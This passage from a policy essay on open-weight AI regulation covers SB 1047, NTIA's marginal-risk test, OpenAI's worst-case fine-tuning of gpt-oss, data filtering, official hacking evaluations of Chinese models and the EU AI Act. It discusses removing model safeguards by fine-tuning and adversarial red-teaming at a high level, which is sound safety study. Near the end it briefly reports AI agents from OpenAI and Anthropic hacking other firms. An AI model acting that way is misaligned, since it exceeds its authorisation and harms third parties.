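Suppose a laboratory publishes a covered model, and a start-up spends $1 million on fine-tuning that removes the safeguards. A customer then follows the altered model's precise instructions to disable hospitals across California, causing $600 million of damage. A break-in at a single hospital, as in the earlier example, would normally fall far short of a critical harm. If computing costs $2.82 an hour, the start-up's $1 million buys about 5 × 10^23 operations, less than 2 percent of the final bill's fine-tuning threshold.

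Under the February text, the laboratory had to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, including any that would appear only after expert fine-tuning. Certifying the model as safe did not protect the laboratory if it had overlooked a risk that another developer or a standards body had already identified. Without a valid certificate, it needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from making dangerous derivatives of the model, and perhaps the ability to shut down the start-up's copy. The start-up would have had almost no duties even if it had spent $50 million, because the main duties applied only to developers of original models.

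Under the final text, the start-up had still spent too little to count as a developer, so it and its customer were subject only to other laws, such as those on negligence and computer crime. The laboratory no longer had to be able to shut the copy down, but it still had to show that it had tested for this kind of modification and taken reasonable care before release. If it had found that a cheap fine-tune produced a capable hacking tool and released the model anyway, the Attorney General would have had a strong case against it.

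The laboratory's lawyers could have tried to use the drafting mistake to argue that a copy with only $1 million of fine-tuning was not a derivative. This would not always have protected the laboratory, because the state could still have argued that the original model had itself "materially enabled" the attack. If training had cost $196 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $19.6 million, plus damages. Li's claim that the bill made the original developer liable for misuse along with the culprit is too strong for the final text, under which the state had to prove that the developer had broken one of its duties.

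### The academic dispute

Academics were divided over SB 1047. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, along with junior researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California. According to CalChamber, the signers expected fewer open releases, called forecasts of AI risk unscientific and thought the bill's allowances for open-weight models were inadequate. In September, three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, were the first to sign an *Open Letter* asking for a veto. It collected 228 signatures, mostly from people in industry. Gonzalez warned that the bill would kill open-source development that researchers need, including AI safety researchers.

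The supporters were equally distinguished. Stuart Russell, who also teaches at Berkeley, signed the August letter with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic supporters in a press release reproduced in the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

Li claimed that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI", but she acknowledged in the same article that academic models fell below the threshold. A university running 1,000 H100 chips continuously at the speed assumed earlier would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations and more than two years to reach the threshold for fine-tuning. Even Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model would not have been covered.

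Public universities might have been exempt from the bill, whatever models they trained. The bill defined a developer as a "person", and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". That wording arguably excluded the University of California, but it would have covered Stanford, which is private.

Li was worried about a future in which governments invested much more in academic AI. A private university that spent over $100 million on one training run could have been covered, but its model would be on the scale of a frontier company's, and the university's nonprofit status would not make the model safer. Li's concern fits the February text better. That version had no cost condition and included models that performed similarly to frontier models, so it might have covered an efficient academic model.

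Her stronger argument is that students and researchers study open-weight models that companies pay to train, so a law that exempts universities can still hurt them if it discourages those companies from publishing the models. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents said that firms such as Meta might close their models to reduce their liability. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out.

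The prediction is plausible for the largest models, because a company could avoid much of the uncertainty about strangers' copies by offering a model only through its own servers. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open releases despite the amendments. Bengio largely agreed about future models much more advanced than those of 2024, but considered the burden justified because nobody can take back a dangerous release. Most academic work at the time would have lost little, since the threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train the most advanced models then available.

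### CalCompute

The bill's February text also directed the state's Department of Technology to commission consultants to create CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research on safe deployment and for widening access to AI development. Wiener said it would let start-ups, researchers and community groups take part in building large AI systems. The proposal addressed the gap in computing power between universities and large technology companies, which Li herself complained about.

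By August the plan was more modest. A consortium of 14 people from universities, labour groups and other organisations would design a framework for the cluster, CalCompute, and report to the legislature by January 2026. The consortium would also try to place CalCompute within the University of California. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, opponents complained that the cluster had shrunk to a feasibility study and might never exist. Their complaint had some merit, although even the original plan depended on funding from the legislature. SB 53 revived the proposal in 2025.

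### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had worried publicly about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community", as Covington & Burling reported. But *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) doesn't mention open source or open weights. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's thresholds, which were based on computation and cost. He argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even for basic functions, and did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

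Governor Newsom accepted that California might need its own law and rejected the idea of waiting for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. His reasoning is less reassuring for universities than the veto itself, because the bill's cost threshold had kept their models out of its scope. A law that instead covered small, specialised models with dangerous capabilities could apply to a university biology laboratory that S.B. 1047 would not have covered.

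After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to study frontier models and recommend safeguards. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, its leaders were Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

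## The US government's 2024 report on open weights and the evidence since

While California's legislature was amending SB 1047, the federal government was also studying open weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had told the Commerce Department to do so, and one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor them and stay able to restrict some of them later. This was advice to the president, so it created no licence or duty for developers.

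### The marginal-risk test

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk. This approach comes largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to deliberate misuse.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework. For the hospital break-in described earlier, an analyst would first specify the threat, such as an unskilled criminal attacking a hospital network. The analyst would then establish how often such attacks succeed without open models and what defences hospitals already have. The remaining steps are to present evidence of how much the published weights add to the risk, assess how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

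Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. But they reported only that evidence was lacking, not that open models are safe.

NTIA set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models that people can already download. The last condition matters especially for restrictions, because they cannot recall models already released.

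The obvious objection is that the baseline for comparison changes with each release. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass, although the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. NTIA saw part of this problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

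Defenders of the test can reply that blocking a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. This is a good reason not to block that particular model, but it does not show that the model is safe, and a regulator who relies on the comparison alone might never act. Regulators could instead measure danger against a fixed point in the past, and compare a model with those currently available only to decide whether a restriction would still help.

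### When NTIA would restrict weights

NTIA recommended that the government choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and consider intervening when a threshold is crossed and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The possible interventions included licensing certain models before release, allowing public access only through hosted services, and banning release altogether. NTIA thought such restrictions would heavily burden open development and should require significant evidence.

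An appendix works through one example, in which a model helps someone make a weapon. The response depends on how much training the person needs and how easily they can get the materials:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
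| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Only option listed | Only option listed | No | No |

"Possible" means that restricting models is one of several options, which usually include controls on the materials. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to experts in each field, so nobody can look up whether a threshold has been crossed.

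The report also asked the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. Closed models would serve as an early warning, which NTIA needed because most research examined models that were already public, so proof that a release was dangerous might come only after the release.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

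A developer can get some of that evidence earlier by attacking its own model. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model before the release to make it as dangerous as possible.

For biology, the OpenAI team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model could browse the web during this training. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered versions with other open and closed models.

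According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these tests were partly meant to show whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a level in the company's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help with a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. An internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The altered model also performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High.

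OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most evaluations, it found another open model that scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release might raise biological capabilities slightly. This second question is NTIA's marginal comparison. It complements the first, which uses a fixed baseline that other companies' releases cannot shift.

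The tests were probably harsh for their time, since few attackers have OpenAI's training tools or expertise. But the weights will still be available when those tools improve, and a later attacker may draw more capability from the model than OpenAI did in 2025. OpenAI also designed the tests, defined High and decided that the model had passed, and no authority had to agree.

The main compute thresholds would not have covered gpt-oss-120b either. OpenAI says training the model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $6 million at $2.82 an hour. Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, training would have used roughly 7.5 × 10^24 operations, below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and SB 1047's threshold of 10^26.

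### Leaving the knowledge out

Users can train away a published model's refusals, so in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to leave less dangerous knowledge in the model for an attacker to uncover. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training text and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this attack, whereas earlier methods, which alter a model after its main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects from the filtering.

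The largest of these attacks takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula for training compute, which costs $24 in H100 time. The cost of compute would therefore not deter anyone from repeating it on a model of this size. Finding 300 million tokens of relevant text and knowing which of it is correct is harder.

A more serious weakness, which O'Brien and colleagues found, is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. An attacker can give a downloaded model a web browser, as OpenAI did in its tests. Filtering therefore works best when the dangerous information is hard to find online, and it does less to limit a model's ability to reason with what it finds.

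Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, applied a similar idea to hacking. It cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The biology results may not carry over to hacking, because finding a security hole draws on much of the same skill as fixing ordinary code, and Moonshot advertises the model's progress in coding.

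### Official tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) now do some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

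CAISI also examined the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on known flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a harsher result from the nonprofit SaferAI, in which the model refused no requests in hacking and biology tests. All of these tests used the model with Z.ai's original safeguards in place.

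In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, as the best closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks, it performed about as well as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusted the short tasks more because it had fewer long simulations. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

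One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to carry out on a corporate network of about 20 machines. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

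The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected companies. A separate test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code. The best models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

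### How far open models trail

The size of the lag depends on what researchers measure and when:

| Measurement | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
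| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model's release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index of many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the intervening 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The true gaps are probably longer, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

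The lag was already short when NTIA wrote its report. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released the same month, was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. The later releases he lists were about two to six months behind, with no steady trend. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For example, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability at release but far behind in the joint hacking tests.

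Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model came within two points of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public science test, but scored 42 to Mythos Preview's 80 on a private programming test. The gap may be smaller on the science test partly because that test has become too easy to separate strong models.

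### What a short lag means for regulation

A short lag weakens the case for stopping any one release. If a rival's downloadable model is already as good, blocking the new one costs an attacker almost nothing, while researchers and small companies lose a model they could have studied or adapted. At present this argument especially favours American developers, because blocking Ergo would leave the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone. That is one argument for the exemption the federal government gave American open models in 2026.

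The same short lag makes the next advance harder to contain. If the current gaps hold, an open model will match the general abilities of December 2026's best closed models around March 2027, and their hacking abilities by June or July. Once those abilities are available in an open model, no developer will be able to control who uses them. AISI describes the period before such a release as time for defenders to prepare. It warns that it cannot predict from its measurements whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

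Open models can catch up with closed ones faster than legislatures pass laws. SB 1047 spent nearly seven months in California's legislature, about as long as the whole lag in cybersecurity, and the governor then vetoed it. A government that starts drafting a law only after a closed model shows a dangerous ability will probably finish too late to affect the first open model with that ability, so it would need the legal power beforehand.

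Regulators have a little more time to respond to very large open-weight models. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per weight, a model that size needs about 3 terabytes of memory, or at least 38 H100s, so most users will rent access from a hosting company that can watch for abuse. NTIA noted that very large models tend to depend on commercial data centres. But this advantage fades, because models that run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

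### Whether NTIA's conditions are met

The case for restriction is strongest in cybersecurity. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited automated search for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, based on experience with earlier technology. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Closed models may be as capable, but their developers can refuse such work and ban the customer, so the open model plausibly meets NTIA's first condition.

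Real-world harm is harder to attribute. In October 2026, a wave of serious software flaws came to light, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), a researcher known for work on open models, treated it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also saw people and money pouring into repairs. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, security researchers had found the wave's best-known flaws, in the programming language PHP, with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Those discoveries are evidence about AI in general, but only weak evidence about the added risk of open weights.

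The public evidence on biological weapons is insufficient. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with them than information on the internet. OpenAI's 2025 tests found that its open model gave at most slightly more help than other open models. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, which is a bad sign, but CAISI measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

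NTIA's third condition limits the case for restrictions in cybersecurity, because a restriction could reduce risk only if it stopped a model clearly better at hacking than those already available, such as one that could reliably complete "The Last Ones". There is now enough evidence to justify at least reviewing such a model before release. But the next one may well come from China, and NTIA acknowledged that restrictions depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones. No study has yet weighed the added attacks against what defenders and researchers would lose from a restriction, so whether the risks "substantially outweigh" the benefits remains a matter of judgement.

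## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union had just adopted a law that covers open-weight models when NTIA advised the US government not to restrict them for the time being. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act does not require a licence for these models. The developer of a very large one must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but can publish the model without waiting for a reply. The Commission can later fine the developer or order a recall.

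The Act leaves open some important questions for open-weight and academic developers, such as who is responsible for a modified copy of a model. Most of the current answers come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

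### Two levels of duties

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's indicative test is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. That much compute costs about $196,000, so a well-funded university group can exceed the threshold.

The test has exceptions. Even at 10^24 FLOP, a model is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or simulate physical systems such as the weather, which exempts a lot of academic work in the natural sciences from these rules. A smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

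The upper level covers models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training starts because developers plan their computing in advance.

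The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the main duties at each level:

| Duty | General-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative (foreign developers) | Yes | Waived | Yes |
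| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. This could help open-weight developers, because the standard rises with the frontier and open models trail it by months. But the developer must supply the evidence and comply with every duty while the Commission decides. A university model slightly above the threshold and two years behind the frontier would have a reasonable case. The best open model probably would not, since a model can be among the most advanced without being the best. Safeguards don't support the argument,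 because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The guidelines also settle some of the counting questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about compute thresholds. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer must include the compute it used to generate private artificial training data, even for samples it discarded. It can leave out exploratory experiments that only added to its staff's knowledge, and the training of a larger model that it then distilled, or used to teach a smaller one. A distilled model can therefore have much of a frontier model's ability and stay well below 10^25, in which case it would enter the upper level only if the Commission designated it.

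### What counts as open source, and what it saves

Below the systemic-risk level, the open-source exemption frees a developer from preparing the two sets of documentation and, if it is outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and publish a summary of the training content on an official template. The Commission says these duties remain because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

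To count as open source under Article 53 of the AI Act, a model's developer must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The training data and code can stay private, so this definition is looser than the Open Source Initiative's.

The Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it limits use to research or noncommercial purposes, or if it makes companies with a large number of users ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer may still require credit, insist that derivatives carry the same terms, and verify users' identities for security. It may also prohibit especially dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

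A developer that charges for its model loses the exemption, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. It counts a dual licence that is free for academics but not for companies, and a model available only on the developer's own website if users must pay or see advertisements. It also counts collecting users' personal data, unless the developer uses the data only for security. Developers may still sell optional services. A laboratory could publish its weights for everyone and sell hosting, but it could not fund free academic access by charging companies for the same weights.

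### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act waives the documentation requirement for open models because an open release already gives outsiders some of the information the documentation would contain. But publishing a model's weights doesn't establish whether the model could help someone attack a hospital, and it prevents the developer from withdrawing the model if it could. The exemption therefore doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether the model is open or closed.

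Some of those duties, such as reducing risks throughout the model's life and protecting the weights from theft, fit published weights badly.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, partly addresses this. Signatories have to secure a model's weights only until they publish them. Their safeguards must be robust enough for the planned method of release, including against fine-tuning attacks, and they promise to release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This last commitment is the demanding one for an open-weight developer. If its own tests showed that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning produced a capable hacking tool, it would struggle to justify publication, although it would make that judgement itself.

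The rest of the Code places lighter requirements on open models. The transparency chapter doesn't apply to those that qualify for the exemption. Under the copyright chapter, the developer of an open-source model can use the documentation to warn users against infringement, instead of adding a restriction to the licence.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, declined in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't guarantee that the Commission will find a developer compliant. Only official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according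 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

The Act does not settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes another developer's model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes a "provider", with a developer's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

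Suppose a laboratory uses just over 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To exceed it, a modifier would have to train the model on another 5.6 trillion tokens, which would cost about $6.5 million at $2.82 per H100-hour. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/55,000 of the threshold, and costs about $118.

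A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original took. If it can't reasonably find out or estimate the figure, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model:

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the original figure | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP ($650,000) | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP ($65,000) |
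| Just over 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ($6.5 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ($6.5 million) |
| 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP ($65 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ($6.5 million) |

When users don't know a model's training compute, the threshold is usually lower, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. An open-weight developer can prevent this by stating how many tokens it trained on, since users can already see how many parameters the model has.

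A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties, starting with notification. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the modifier has to comply at once, even if the original developer has until August 2027 because its model was on the market before August 2025.

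This rule measures how much compute a modification uses, which is a poor guide to its danger. The stranger in the hospital example removes a model's refusals using a tiny fraction of the threshold. That plainly changes the model's risk, and the Commission's general test could arguably cover it. But the Commission also says in its FAQ that developers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The stranger would almost certainly have no duties as a provider, and the hosting company would not acquire them merely by running his copy.

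A developer whose model has systemic risk would still have to consider people who modify it. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It justifies this threshold partly on the ground that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is close to what SB 1047 would have required. The guidelines don't cover compensation for harm, because liability falls under other laws.

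### A university that publishes its weights

The Act excludes models that a developer creates and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university can therefore train a model of any size and study it in its own laboratory without taking on these duties.

One of the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, would excuse people who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research, while encouraging them to comply voluntarily. This goes further than the articles and supports a generous reading of them, but a recital can only help a court interpret the articles and can't create an exemption that they don't contain.

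Publishing the weights for everyone makes the university's position much less certain. Digital for Planet, a European nonprofit, interprets the guidelines as protecting research models only until their developers place them on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. The guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. Public bodies can also be providers.

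A university's best argument that it isn't covered by the Act is that uploading a model is not a commercial activity. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission tells developers to consult, this depends case by case on how regularly an organisation supplies something and what it intends. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally don't count as commercial, but a nonprofit can still act commercially. The Act probably doesn't cover a research group that publishes one model alongside a scientific paper, but it probably does cover a university that releases a new version every few months and helps companies adopt it.

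The argument that the model serves only research is weaker if the licence invites everyone to use it for any purpose. A research-only licence would be better evidence, but it would disqualify the model from the open-source exemption. A university that chose one and then lost the argument about research would have more duties than if it had published on fully open terms:

| What the university does | Case for the research exclusion | Duties if that case fails |
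|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model in its laboratory | Strong | Does not arise |
| Publishes a model of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, research-only licence | Fairly good | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary |
| Publishes the same model, fully open licence | Weaker | Copyright policy, data summary |
| Publishes a model with systemic risk | Depends on the licence and the circumstances | All of the duties, whatever the licence |

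The cautious course for a project such as Apertus, an open language model from Swiss universities, is to use an open licence and still prepare the copyright policy and data summary. In a joint project the coordinator is usually the provider, so a university that leads a consortium could be responsible for every member's data.

The Commission originally proposed a lower compute threshold for general-purpose models. It raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP after deciding that several of its examples below that level, which came from academic groups and research nonprofits, were not typical of the models the Act should cover. The change protects academics who train small models, but not universities that train models above the threshold.

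### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a university or nonprofit laboratory could be fined up to €15 million even if it has little revenue.

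The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had only 36 people in its evaluation unit when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports that developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties.

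The enforcement reported so far concerns accidents involving AI agents, not the publication of weights. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Act's first test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, though lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Hugging Face was one victim of an OpenAI agent. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

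In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall of an open-weight model could reach only the official download and perhaps the European companies that host copies.

The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the rules for AI systems in high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not roll back any rule already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the duties for general-purpose models remain.

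Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the Act has prohibited supplying AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the supplier has reasonable safeguards. This affects people who publish image generators, and the Act's broader exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. The amendment's recitals take account of open releases. A supplier has to anticipate users who get round its safeguards without significant technical modification, and what it must do about misuse after release depends partly on how it released the system. The recitals also list cleaning the training data as a possible safeguard, which an open-weight developer can do before publication.

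### Too heavy or too easy to use

Before the Act passed, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and other organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), which asked legislators to clarify that sharing AI components in public repositories would not by itself trigger the Act's requirements. They also wanted a workable research exemption and proportionate rules for large models.

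The Act's open-source exemption removes most of the paperwork for models below 10^25 FLOP, and under the Act's recitals, uploading a model for free does not in itself count as charging for it. But the Commission still treats uploading a model as placing it on the market, and the research exclusion is hard to apply to research that is published openly, as is normal in science. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published two days after the duties took effect, was meant to help developers work out whether the rules applied to them. For a small laboratory without lawyers, working that out may be a bigger burden than writing the two documents the Act still requires.

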